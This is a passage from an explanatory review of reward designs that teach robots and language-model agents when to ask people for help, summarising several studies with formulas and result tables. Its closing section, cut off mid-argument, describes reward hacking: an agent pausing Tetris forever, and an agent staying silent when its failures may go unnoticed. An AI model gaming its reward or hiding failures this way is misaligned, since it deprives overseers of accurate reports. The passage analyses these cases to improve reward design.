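Here $h$ is how helpful this person is compared with the average, and the robot cannot observe it directly. Busyness $b$ is the minimum time the person needs to reach their next job divided by the time they have, so it is 0 when they are free. The variable ρ is the share of the robot's last five encounters with the person in which it asked for help. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ come from the data.

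In this model, the probability of helping varies widely between people. If an average person would help with probability 0.29 in some situation, someone whose $h$ is one unit higher would help with probability 0.53, and someone whose $h$ is one unit lower would help with probability 0.13. Some players helped only in their free time, while others risked being late.

Busy players helped much less often. Frequent requests made no significant difference to players with free time, but they made busy players less likely to help. The model reflects this by including ρ only as a multiple of $b$. Each request raises ρ by up to 0.2 until five more encounters have passed, which lowers the chance of help if the person is busy during that time. A robot that plans ahead with this model therefore has a reason to limit its requests even if its reward contains no help penalty.

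The robot also has to find out who is helpful. Nanavati and colleagues include the robot's uncertainty about $h$ in the planning problem, so it may ask a stranger partly to learn how they respond. In a second user study, they compared this robot with one whose model left out individual differences and another whose model left out busyness and past requests. Their robot performed 1.5 times as well as either. It asked for help 1.2 times less often but received more help on average.

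These figures describe paid players in a game. Each player experienced only one frequency of requests, so the frequency effect rests on comparisons between different people. The fitted curve also does not capture the rises and falls in the data as frequency changed. Another limitation for reward design is that the model predicts how likely someone is to help, not how much the request burdens them. A robot that relies on this model alone will tend to ask the most obliging people, who may find the requests just as tiresome as everyone else does.

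### Predicted workload as the price of a question

When a robot feeds someone who cannot eat unaided, the helper is always present and usually has a strong interest in the robot's success. The designer then needs to know how tiring each question is for the helper. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (*To Ask or Not To Ask*, 2024) built a model to predict this and used its output as the penalty for asking for help.

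The data came from an online study of 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with them, and three occupational therapists who restricted their own movement to imitate the effects of a stroke. Every one or two minutes, a simulated robot asked a question. Participants had to name a food from a list, draw a box around it, or explain in their own words why the robot had failed to pick it up. In some sessions they also had to add numbers or transcribe a video. After each question they rated their workload on a shortened version of the NASA-TLX.

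The model predicts workload at time $t$ as

$$WL_t = \gamma\, WL_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \mathbf{w}_i^{\top} \mathbf{x}_{t-i} + w_0.$$

$WL_0$ is the person's initial workload. The vector $\mathbf{x}_{t-i}$ describes the question asked $i$ steps ago and what else the person was doing. Each step lasts ten seconds. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constants γ and $w_0$ are estimated from the data. Because the sum covers the last $H$ steps, a recent question can raise the predicted workload for the next one. For example, the model might predict a workload of 0.35 for a question after a quiet period and 0.45 for the same question just after another one.

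The robot treats each bite as a separate decision, an arrangement called a contextual bandit. It can try one of six ways of picking up the food, or ask the person which of the six to use. The reward for each decision is

$$w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + (1 - w_{\text{task}})\, r_{\text{WL}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the probability of picking up the food, and $r_{\text{WL}}$ is $-WL_t$ if the robot asks and 0 otherwise. If $w_{\text{task}}$ is 0.7, for example, a question that raises workload by 0.35 must raise the chance of success by at least 0.15 to be worthwhile.

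The robot has no exact measure of how much an answer would help, so it calculates how wrong its own choice could be. It subtracts a pessimistic estimate for its best action from an optimistic estimate for its second-best one. It asks for help if this gap exceeds $w$ times the predicted workload, where $w$ is a scaling factor.

Suppose the two actions have estimated success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, each uncertain by 0.2 in either direction. The gap is $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. With $w = 0.8$, the robot asks after a quiet period, when the threshold is 0.28, but does not ask right after another question, when the threshold is 0.36. Once experience has reduced the uncertainty to 0.05, the gap is 0 and the robot acts alone. This rule is cautious because it uses the worst plausible loss from acting alone, which is usually larger than the expected loss.

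In a simulation with 16 foods, the robot's balance between task success and asking questions depended heavily on the workload model. A robot that never asked earned an average task reward of 0.29, and one that always asked earned 0.73. With the workload model for people without limitations, the robot asked 87% of the time and earned 0.67. With the model for people with limitations, it earned 0.34, only slightly more than if it never asked.

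The two groups' average workload ratings were much closer than these results suggest, at 0.36 and 0.40 on the same scale. Some of the drop in questions probably comes from other settings that changed along with the workload model, because a simpler rule that ignores predicted workload also asked far less often (16% of the time instead of 56%). Still, a robot that asks someone fewer questions because questions tire them will also drop more of their food. Only people with limitations can say whether they prefer that trade-off, and workload ratings do not measure this preference.

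Banerjee and colleagues then tested a real robot with 19 people, using banana slices, baby carrots and cantaloupe. Task success was 26% higher than with the robot that never asked, and the increase in workload was 47% smaller than with the robot that always asked. Only one participant had a severe mobility limitation, so the test provides little evidence about the robot's intended users.

### Rewarding requests that prove useful

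In the Spot study, the reward instead depends on what the robot achieves after it requests help. Jiang and colleagues predict whether help will lead to progress, while Nanavati and colleagues predict whether the person will agree to give it. The table lists every case in the reward, where $\Delta$ is the area gained after the supervisor's help.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new area during a step | +1 |
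| The robot explores no new area during a step | −1 |
| It requests help, and the help leads to progress | $1 + 10 \cdot \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$ |
| It requests help, and the help leads to no progress | −1 |
| Nobody responds, and the robot gets moving alone | −1 |
| Nobody responds, and the robot stays stuck | +1 |

The fraction in the third row is a sigmoid, a curve that rises from one half towards 1 as $\Delta$ grows from zero. If $\Delta$ is in square metres, a gain of 1 earns 8.3, a gain of 3 earns 10.5 and a gain of 5 earns 10.9, and larger gains earn almost no more. In the simulated tests, the robot gained 5 to 15 square metres on average in the ten seconds after a request, depending on the method and the supervisor. The robot therefore earns more for useful help than for useless help, but almost the same for good help as for excellent help.

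The last row gives a stuck robot +1 for asking for help even when no one answers. Carrying on without progress would earn it −1. Without the reward for asking, a distracted supervisor who repeatedly failed to answer could teach the robot to stay silent when it most needed help.

Because the reward ignores the supervisor's time, the large bonus for useful help might also encourage unnecessary requests. The training method may help keep requests rare. Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded experience without trying anything new. From the 134 simulated episodes and the added data, they produced more than 99,000 training sequences of 100 steps each, which could overlap. An agent trained on recorded data can overestimate actions that the recordings seldom contain. Their method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of such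 actions. If the recordings contain few requests from a robot that was moving freely, this should discourage such requests whatever the reward.

The network that chooses the action takes as input recent values of the robot's speed, position change, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term reward of asking for help and of continuing alone, and the robot takes the action with the higher estimate. During training, the same network also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. Learning to make these predictions pushes the network to pick out the features that matter for the decision, although the predictions do not directly determine when the robot asks.

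### How the learned alerts performed

Jiang and colleagues first compared policies in 100 simulated runs, half with a model of expert supervisors and half with a model of novices. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The score-based rule used only the two predictions, and had the robot ask for help when expected progress was low without help and high enough with it. LinUCB, the bandit method that Banerjee and colleagues built on, learned from the same data and reward but did not account for later steps.

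| Policy | Area with expert help (m²) | Area with novice help (m²) | Recovery time, expert (s) | Recovery time, novice (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 199 | 190 | 71 | 101 |
| Score-based rule | 219 | 205 | 44 | 64 |
| LinUCB | 224 | 206 | 39 | 57 |
| Reinforcement learning without the two predictions | 220 | 199 | 40 | 46 |
| Full method | 232 | 217 | 29 | 41 |

The full method explored significantly more area than the fixed rule, the score-based rule and LinUCB. Without the extra predictions, reinforcement learning explored slightly less than LinUCB did with the same reward. Planning ahead was therefore not enough to beat the simpler method, and the full method's advantage came from the extra predictions.

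The researchers also replayed each of 40 situations twice, once with a simulated supervisor's help and once without. With help, the robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more. This is better evidence that the help was useful than the area explored after an alert, because the robot would have covered some of that area anyway.

In the outdoor study, participants supervised the real robot under the three alert conditions in random order.

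| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time (s) | not applicable | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts | not applicable | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The learned policy did significantly better than the fixed rule on explored area, number of alerts and workload. The differences in recovery time, trust and perceived usefulness were not significant. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may find a fixed rule easier to trust because its alerts follow obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping, but the trust scores were so close that the difference may be due to chance.

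Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects, because they might not otherwise have noticed that the robot was stuck. In the virtual office, however, busy people were the least willing to help. The difference probably arose because the office players had no stake in the mail robot's task, while the supervisors were responsible for the exploring robot and had to watch it whenever it could not alert them. A designer who penalizes requests more heavily whenever the person is busy could therefore increase a supervisor's workload.

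Jiang and colleagues trained the policy with only one set of reward terms, so the study cannot show which parts of the reward produced these results. Nobody knows whether a bonus of 5 instead of 10 would have led to fewer alerts, or whether the reward for unanswered requests made any difference. The simulation does not test the reward for unanswered requests, because the simulated supervisors always responded immediately. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain the policy with different values and compare the number of alerts, the explored area and the workload.

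The outdoor comparison also left out LinUCB and the score-based rule, which had beaten the fixed rule in simulation. A simpler method might therefore provide some of the learned policy's advantage outdoors. The participants were mostly novices, and experts may need fewer or different alerts.

### Rewarding the right decision about asking

A designer can also base the reward for asking on whether the robot needed the answer. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a household robot that assists the same person over several days. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name that looks for mistakes before a takeover.) Every simulated hour, the robot sees part of what the person is doing, guesses their intention and then guesses which tasks would help. It can ask one question about the intention and another about the tasks, within a daily help budget.

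The reward for each of these decisions depends on whether the robot's own guess was good enough to act on. The clarification cost $c$ is the penalty for asking one question.

| | The guess is good enough | The guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | +1 | −1 |
| The robot asks | $-c$ | $1 - c$ |

Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is good enough. Acting without asking has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, and asking has an expected reward of $1 - p - c$. Looking at one decision alone, the robot should ask when

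$$p < \frac{2 - c}{3}.$$

At $c = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.6, much lower than the 0.9 given by the rule for a single request. Under that rule, if success is worth 1, failure loses 1 and the person's answer is always right, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below $1 - c/2$.

The thresholds differ because PACT's reward gives the robot no credit for success after an unnecessary question. The person still gets the right assistance, but the robot earns $-c$ instead of $1 - c$, which adds a hidden penalty of 1 to every unnecessary question. Even if $c$ were 0, the robot would not ask when it was more than two thirds sure. A designer who set $c$ to the measured cost of a question would get a robot that asks too rarely, unless people dislike unnecessary questions enough to justify the penalty.

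He and colleagues trained a second policy, ASK-L2D, that lacks this hidden penalty. It minimises the expected cost of errors and questions, so it should ask when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule with the costs rescaled.

The researchers tested both policies with 10 simulated people in five simulated homes. In some tests the robot stayed with one person for five days, and in others it alternated among three people. The policies that could ask generally identified people's intentions and needs better than a robot that had to rely on its guesses. The benefit was clearest in the harder version of the task, where the robot got no written description of what the person was doing.

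Asking more questions did not reliably improve assistance. A language model that decided when to ask after seeing two examples was accurate but asked the most questions. The reinforcement-learning policy and ASK-L2D reached high accuracy with fewer questions, so they scored well on a measure that divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. Both tended to ask often at first and less as they learned about the person. A more cautious prompting method asked few questions but was less accurate on average.

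The similar results for the two learned policies suggest that the hidden penalty did little harm here. The comparison is a weak test, though, because the paper neither gives a value for $c$ nor compares different values, and the daily budget also limited how often each policy could ask for help.

Training with this reward would be harder with real people, because scoring a decision requires checking whether the robot's guess was good enough, even when the robot asked for help. In the simulation, an automated judge compared each guess with the simulated person's hidden needs. A real person would have to review the robot's guesses at the end of the day, and the reward does not account for this additional help.

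The simulated people also always gave the correct answer and never grew tired of questions. In earlier tests, their daily routines resembled those of real people, and participants recognised the same simulated person from different behaviour 76% of the time. Those tests did not cover how people respond when a robot keeps asking them what they want.

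## Language-model agents that question their users

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step of a task, such as searching the web, editing code or sending its user a question. Users often leave out details that the agent needs. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who asks for a report about research agents but cares only about commercial products. An agent that guesses wrongly can spend half an hour on a report the manager can't use.

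Most of the robots described so far chose from a short list of requests. But a language-model agent can ask anything, so the user's effort and the value of the answer both depend on what it asks and how it words the question.

### A fixed penalty for each human step

In an early design called ReHAC, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, used the reward

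$$R(s,a) = T(s,a) - \lambda\, C(s,a).$$

Here $T$ is the team's expected task reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $C$ is the number of steps the person takes from then on. At every step, a trained policy determines whether the agent or the person acts. When the person acts, they do the whole step, such as choosing the next Wikipedia search, rather than answering a question.

Feng and colleagues tested ReHAC with people on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When they raised $\lambda$ from 0.06 to 0.1, people did a smaller share of the steps and the answers got worse. They also tested an agent prompted to decide for itself when to hand over to a person. ReHAC used about 30% more human steps than this agent at $\lambda = 0.06$ and about 20% fewer at $\lambda = 0.1$, and earned a higher total reward at both settings.

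The same penalty produced very different amounts of human work on different tasks. With $\lambda = 0.08$, GPT-4, standing in for the person, did 51% of the steps on HotpotQA but only 4% on a set of database queries. The reported rewards imply about 1.9 human steps per HotpotQA question and 0.24 per database query. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so these rates are weak evidence of how much help current models need.

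CollabLLM (2025) penalises the length of the conversation instead. According to Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, its reward combines task completion with efficient use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Length is easy to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the user's effort. A user may need an hour to answer "Which update caused this?" and only seconds to answer a long question with three options.

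### Penalties that depend on effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, based the penalty on how hard each question is to answer. They had a language model rewrite detailed tasks as vague requests, which cut the average coding task description from 194 words to 11. The agent sees only the vague request, while a simulated user holds the full description, answers the agent's questions and rates the effort each one takes.

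| Effort | What the user has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer from the full description | +0.05 in total, if every question is low-effort |
| Medium | Think about the question, then reply "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Do extra work, such as inspecting the code | −0.5 per question |

The agent also earns a task reward and a reward for following the user's stated preferences, such as asking only multiple-choice questions. The total reward is the sum of the three.

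Suppose the agent has to find the functions that a programmer needs to change. Its task reward is an F1 score, which is 1 if it lists exactly the right functions and lower if it misses some or adds wrong ones. Without the preference reward, four possible attempts would score as follows.

| What the agent asks | Task reward | Effort reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One low-effort question | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.65 |
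| One low-effort and one medium-effort question | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| One low-effort and one high-effort question | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.40 |

The agent also loses the bonus when it asks its first high-effort question, so that question has to raise the task reward by more than 0.55 to be worthwhile. In the last row the gain is only 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.90. The agent therefore learns not to ask, even though a programmer might gladly spend five minutes on that improvement.

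Sun and colleagues trained the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same task and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Their version first limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1. On web-research questions, where an answer earns either 1 or 0, this limit cancels the bonus when the agent succeeds and the penalties when it fails. A failed attempt with five high-effort questions therefore scores the same as a failed attempt with none.

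In preliminary tests, the penalties greatly reduced the number of questions.

| Effort reward | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the poor questions, but also 70% of the good ones, even though low-effort questions carry no penalty. The agent probably could not predict which questions the user would find easy, so it asked fewer questions overall. The bonus restored less than a fifth of the lost good questions.

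Sun and colleagues then trained agents with different parts of the reward and tested them on vague requests. In the table, an "easy session" is one that never requires more than low effort from the user. If the agent gives a wrong answer without asking any questions, that counts as high effort, because the user has to find and correct the mistake.

| Agent | Coding: task score | Coding: easy sessions | Research: task score | Research: easy sessions |
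|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 18.2 | 37.6% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 25.5 | 39.6% |
| Task and preference rewards | 53.4 | 37.8% | 23.0 | 44.8% |
| Task and effort rewards | 55.5 | 87.2% | 26.6 | 47.4% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 26.6 | 47.7% |
| GPT-5, without this training | 55.8 | 36.6% | 22.5 | 43.2% |

On coding, adding the effort reward to the other two rewards doubled the share of easy sessions, and the task score rose slightly. The good questions that disappeared in the preliminary tests may therefore have been redundant. Sun and colleagues argue that agents without the effort reward ask so many poor questions that their work suffers. The evidence is weak, because the agent trained only on the task reward scored slightly higher on coding than the one trained on all three rewards, and slightly lower on a set of only 100 research questions.

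The agent also learned when to ask questions. It went from asking at least one question on 50% of vague coding requests to doing so on 100%, and it still seldom asked when the request was complete. Trained agents that could not ask questions scored 44.1 on vague requests and 64.5 on complete ones, so the agent with all three rewards closed about 60% of that gap.

### Why a fixed penalty can reduce task success

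Yao and colleagues tested the simplest formula directly. They trained agents to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau) - w\,U(\tau)\big],$$

where $R$ is the task reward in an episode $\tau$, $U$ is the number of turns that involve the user, and $w$ is a fixed penalty per turn. They compared three values of $w$. Raising it reduced the number of user turns, but it also reduced task success.

The tests were three guessing games of up to 15 turns each. In Function-Gym, the agent works out a hidden arithmetic formula by trying different inputs. In Telepathy-Gym, it identifies a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. In Turtle-Gym, it uses similar questions to discover the twist behind a strange story. A "user turn" in these games means that the agent submits an answer for the user to check, so the yes-or-no questions do not count.

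Yao and colleagues blame infrequent rewards and missing skills. The agent earns a reward only when it submits a correct answer, so it learns little about which earlier steps were useful. With a higher penalty, it learns to submit fewer answers, but not how to collect better evidence first.

Their remedy, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), sets $w$ to 0. The agent first learns from between 80 and 199 example games per task, written by GPT-4o. In these examples, the player keeps a list of hypotheses, revises it when new evidence contradicts it, and plans how to use the remaining turns. Reinforcement learning follows, with a penalty only when the agent submits two answers in a row:

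$$r_t \leftarrow r_t - \lambda_{\text{ans}} \quad \text{if turns } t-1 \text{ and } t \text{ both involve the user.}$$

A further penalty discourages the agent from using up its text allowance on long reasoning before it has gathered enough information.

The main experiments used $\lambda_{\text{ans}} = 0.002$. Three answers in a row lose 0.004 in total, while three answers with a test or question between them lose nothing. The penalty is tiny next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify it. If all eight attempts at a game fail and four of them include three answers in a row, their totals are 0 and −0.004. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns these totals into +1 and −1, as it would with a penalty ten times larger. This may explain why the agent still learned to avoid consecutive answers.

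The table compares BAO with UserRL, an earlier training method, using the same 4-billion-parameter language model. Pass@U-$k$ is Yao and colleagues' term for the pass rate when the agent can submit up to $k$ answers. The score counts every answer the agent submits before the game ends, with partial credit in Turtle-Gym.

| Game and method | Pass@U-1 | Pass@U-2 | Score | Share of turns involving the user |
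|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym: UserRL | 24.4% | 41.0% | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| Function-Gym: BAO | 26.9% | 53.5% | 69.2% | 21.5% |
| Function-Gym: BAO without its examples | 24.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% | 24.8% |
| Function-Gym: BAO without its penalties | 33.3% | 46.2% | 71.8% | 37.6% |
| Telepathy-Gym: UserRL | 48.8% | 51.2% | 65.9% | 42.5% |
| Telepathy-Gym: BAO | 51.2% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Telepathy-Gym: BAO without its examples | 48.8% | 53.7% | 56.1% | 14.5% |
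| Telepathy-Gym: BAO without its penalties | 39.0% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 52.9% |
| Turtle-Gym: UserRL | 4.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 76.2% |
| Turtle-Gym: BAO | 10.6% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Turtle-Gym: BAO without its examples | 8.0% | 9.8% | 11.5% | 33.6% |
| Turtle-Gym: BAO without its penalties | 7.3% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 87.0% |

BAO involved the user in a much smaller share of turns than UserRL did, with equal or better results in every game. Its lead on the first answer is less certain in Function-Gym and Telepathy-Gym. Judging by the reported percentages, these games had about 78 and 41 test problems respectively, so the lead in each is only one or two problems.

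The trade-off remained in Function-Gym, where the agent trained without the penalties had a higher Pass@U-1 and score but involved the user far more. When Yao and colleagues raised $\lambda_{\text{ans}}$ from 0.0005 to 0.005 in the same game, the share of user turns fell from 24% to 21% and the score from 73% to 67%.

These results also leave part of the diagnosis untested, because the main comparison has no agent that learned from the examples and then trained with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty might work well once the agent has the missing skills.

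The lack of a penalty for yes-or-no questions is a bigger problem for applying the method to real users. BAO trains the agent to gather more information before it submits an answer. In Function-Gym, the agent does this by running more calculations, which doesn't burden the user. In the other two games, it asks more questions, which a real user would probably have to answer.

### Rewarding questions that find missing information

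An agent may benefit from asking only if it asks several good questions. Suppose a task has four missing details, the agent can succeed only if it learns all of them, and success is worth 1. The agent asks one question about each detail, at a penalty of 0.1 per question, and each question obtains the detail with probability $h$. The expected reward is $h^4 - 0.4$. An agent that asks well, with $h = 0.9$, earns 0.26. An agent early in training, with $h = 0.5$, earns −0.34, so it learns to stop asking before its questions improve.

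*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks of this kind. People edited 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. An agent must resolve every blocker in a task to pass. It can ask a simulated helper questions, and the helper gives the relevant detail if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

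Trinh and colleagues measure the agent's questions with Ask-F1. Precision $P$ is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall $Q$ is the share of blockers the agent resolves. Then

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}.$$

An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers with 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

Because Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a task, it gives a learning agent little guidance. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained with a reward for each question and another for coverage:

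$$R = 0.3\,n_{\text{hit}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{miss}} + \frac{\text{blockers found}}{\text{all blockers}}.$$

A hit is a question that targets an unresolved blocker, and a miss is an irrelevant or repeated question. With four blockers, a hit adds $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ to the reward and a miss subtracts 0.1, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of a hit exceeds about 15%. The beginner from the earlier example now gains an average of 0.225 per question, which encourages it to keep practising.

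This reward doesn't always favour the agent with the higher Ask-F1. Suppose one agent asks three questions and finds three of the four blockers. It earns a reward of 1.65 and an Ask-F1 of 86%. Another asks eight questions and finds all four, earning a reward of 1.80 and an Ask-F1 of 67%. In HiL-Bench, the reward ranks the agents better than Ask-F1 does, because only the second agent can pass the task. In work where a reasonable guess is often good enough, the second agent's four irrelevant questions could be too many.

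Trinh and colleagues used this reward to train the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 tasks in each domain. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The size of these gains is uncertain because each domain had only 30 test tasks.

Leading models did much worse when they had to ask for missing information. When given all of it, the four models in the main comparison passed between 86% and 91% of database tasks and between 67% and 85% of programming tasks, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. When they had to ask, the best of the four passed 39% of database tasks and 9% of programming tasks. GPT-5.5, which has the highest overall pass rate on the benchmark's longer leaderboard, passed 27% and 32%. None of these models had trained with the HiL-Bench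 reward, so its penalties cannot explain why they asked too little.

The timing of questions matters too. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers when it could inspect the data, but only 11% when it had the task description alone. An agent that must ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know, whatever the penalty for asking.

### Rewarding the information in the answer

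HiL-Bench needs a list of blockers for every task. CIGAsk, by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, estimates a question's value from the correct final answer. After the simulated user replies, a separate language model calculates how likely the correct answer $y^*$ is with the reply $u_t$ and without it. The difference is the counterfactual information gain,

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t),$$

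where $h_{\le t}$ is the conversation so far and $h_{\le t} \setminus u_t$ is the same conversation without the reply. The agent's reward for the question is $0.3 \times \text{IG}_t$, with $\text{IG}_t$ limited to between −0.5 and 2.

For example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request and the agent learns nothing. If it asks which period the user means, the reply "December 31, 2019" identifies the right figure. Suppose this reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6. The information gain is then $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the reward for the question is 0.33.

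This reward helps the agent choose a good question but gives no signal when the agent never asks. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward based on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear.

| | The request is ambiguous | The request is clear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The agent does not ask | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking earns the agent 0.6 more than staying silent when a request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. Based on this reward alone, the agent should ask whenever the probability of ambiguity is above one third. If staying silent on a clear request earned an additional 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

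Li and colleagues tested the two rewards on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. All the agents listed in the table also earned a reward for how closely their final answer matched the correct one.

| Extra reward | Answer score (F1) | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity reward only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
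| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The agent with no extra reward rarely asked questions, even though its reward did not penalize asking about a clear request. It never asked before reinforcement learning, so it had little opportunity to discover that questions help. By contrast, the agent that Sun and colleagues trained without effort penalties asked more than four questions per task. Without a penalty, an agent can therefore ask too much or too little, depending on how it behaved at the start of training.

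The best agent still asked many unnecessary questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, the agent would question the user on about 36 of every 100 requests, 22 of which would be clear. This result depended on the language model. With the same method, an agent using Gemma-2-9B questioned the user on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so roughly 3 of its 16 questions per 100 requests would be unnecessary.

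Li and colleagues also kept the model that scores the replies fixed throughout training. When they used the agent's own changing model instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The size of the ambiguity reward also mattered: the answer score was about 0.70 when the reward was set to either 0.1 or 0.5. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

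Luo and colleagues reward questions that resemble the user's hidden intentions. In the second stage of training, a question that is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one receives a penalty instead. The agent also earns 1 point for asking one thing at a time, 0.5 for asking two and nothing for asking more. However, the conversation lasts a fixed number of turns, so the agent doesn't learn when to stop asking.

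### Which design suits which task

A fixed penalty is reasonable when all questions take about the same effort, the agent already asks sensible ones, and a single answer brings a clear benefit. ReHAC comes close to meeting these conditions because the person always does one step of the task. With a fixed penalty, the designer needs no labels for ambiguity or effort and can adjust the penalty weight λ automatically to meet a help budget.

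When some questions take users more effort to answer than others, a fixed penalty can encourage the agent to ask the wrong ones. Suppose a multiple-choice question would raise the chance of success by 0.15, and a request to debug some code would raise it by 0.30. With a fixed penalty of 0.2, the agent makes the debugging request and skips the easy question. If the penalties reflect effort, at 0.02 for the question and 0.4 for the debugging request, it does the opposite. Sun and colleagues' reward distinguishes requests by effort, but the penalties still need to match what users would accept.

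A fixed penalty is most likely to suppress useful questions early in training, or when the agent needs several answers before it can succeed. Rewards for individual questions work better in these cases, but they require information that is usually available only in training data, such as a list of blockers or the correct answer. Like the reward in the Spot study, they also don't vary with how busy the user is. A designer could first use per-question rewards to teach the agent to ask well, then add a penalty based on the user's actual effort.

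Few studies directly compare penalties with value-based rewards. Li and colleagues compared CIGAsk with SGP (2025), a method that trains agents with an adjustable penalty for asking. On Gemma-2-9B, SGP asked for clarification on 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones, and was far less selective than CIGAsk. But the SGP figures come from its developers' tests, which used a different mix of requests, and the two methods differ in more than their rewards.

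### From simulated users to real ones

Simulated users can provide useful training. Feng and colleagues trained one version of ReHAC with people and another with GPT-4 in their place, then tested both with people. The version trained with GPT-4 did better at two of the three penalties. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was easier to learn from because it behaved more consistently than the human participants.

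In the most informative test with real users, Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with coding agents on 100 tasks. The agent trained with all three rewards received an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 before this training and 3.79 for GPT-5. Participants said it asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of sessions. It solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training, so the better ratings probably came from how it communicated.

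The effort penalties transferred less well. Participants reported that the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than either of the other two. Some also complained that it asked generic questions and got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to differences between simulated and real judgements of effort.

Sun and colleagues tested the same agent with five different language models as the simulated user. The share of easy sessions ranged from 75% to 89%, while the task score varied by less than four points. An agent trained to meet one model's standard for an easy question may therefore not meet another's, and it is even less certain to meet a person's.

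A simulated user that gives wrong answers can also damage training. CIGAsk's answer score fell to 0.677 when a small language model played the user. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, only one of that model's replies was consistent with the user's intention. Real users misremember details and change their minds, so a useful question can get a misleading answer and earn a negative reward.

The participants in Sun and colleagues' study could see the full problem description and a correct solution. Someone reporting a bug normally has neither, and may have to investigate before answering a question that the simulated user rated as easy. Timing real users as they answer would show how closely the three effort levels match the work involved. If a typical high-effort question takes two minutes and saves the user twenty, a penalty of half the reward for a perfect result is much too large.

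## How an agent can score well without serving the team

An agent can sometimes earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Reward terms for human help create more opportunities for reward hacking.

### Silence when failures go unnoticed

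The rule for a single request assumed that every failure lowers the agent's reward. In practice, someone has to notice the failure first. Suppose the team notices a failure with probability $d$, and an unnoticed failure earns as much as a success. Help is then worth only $d(q-p)(V+L)$ to the agent, so asking pays when

$$p < q - \frac{c}{d(V+L)}.$$

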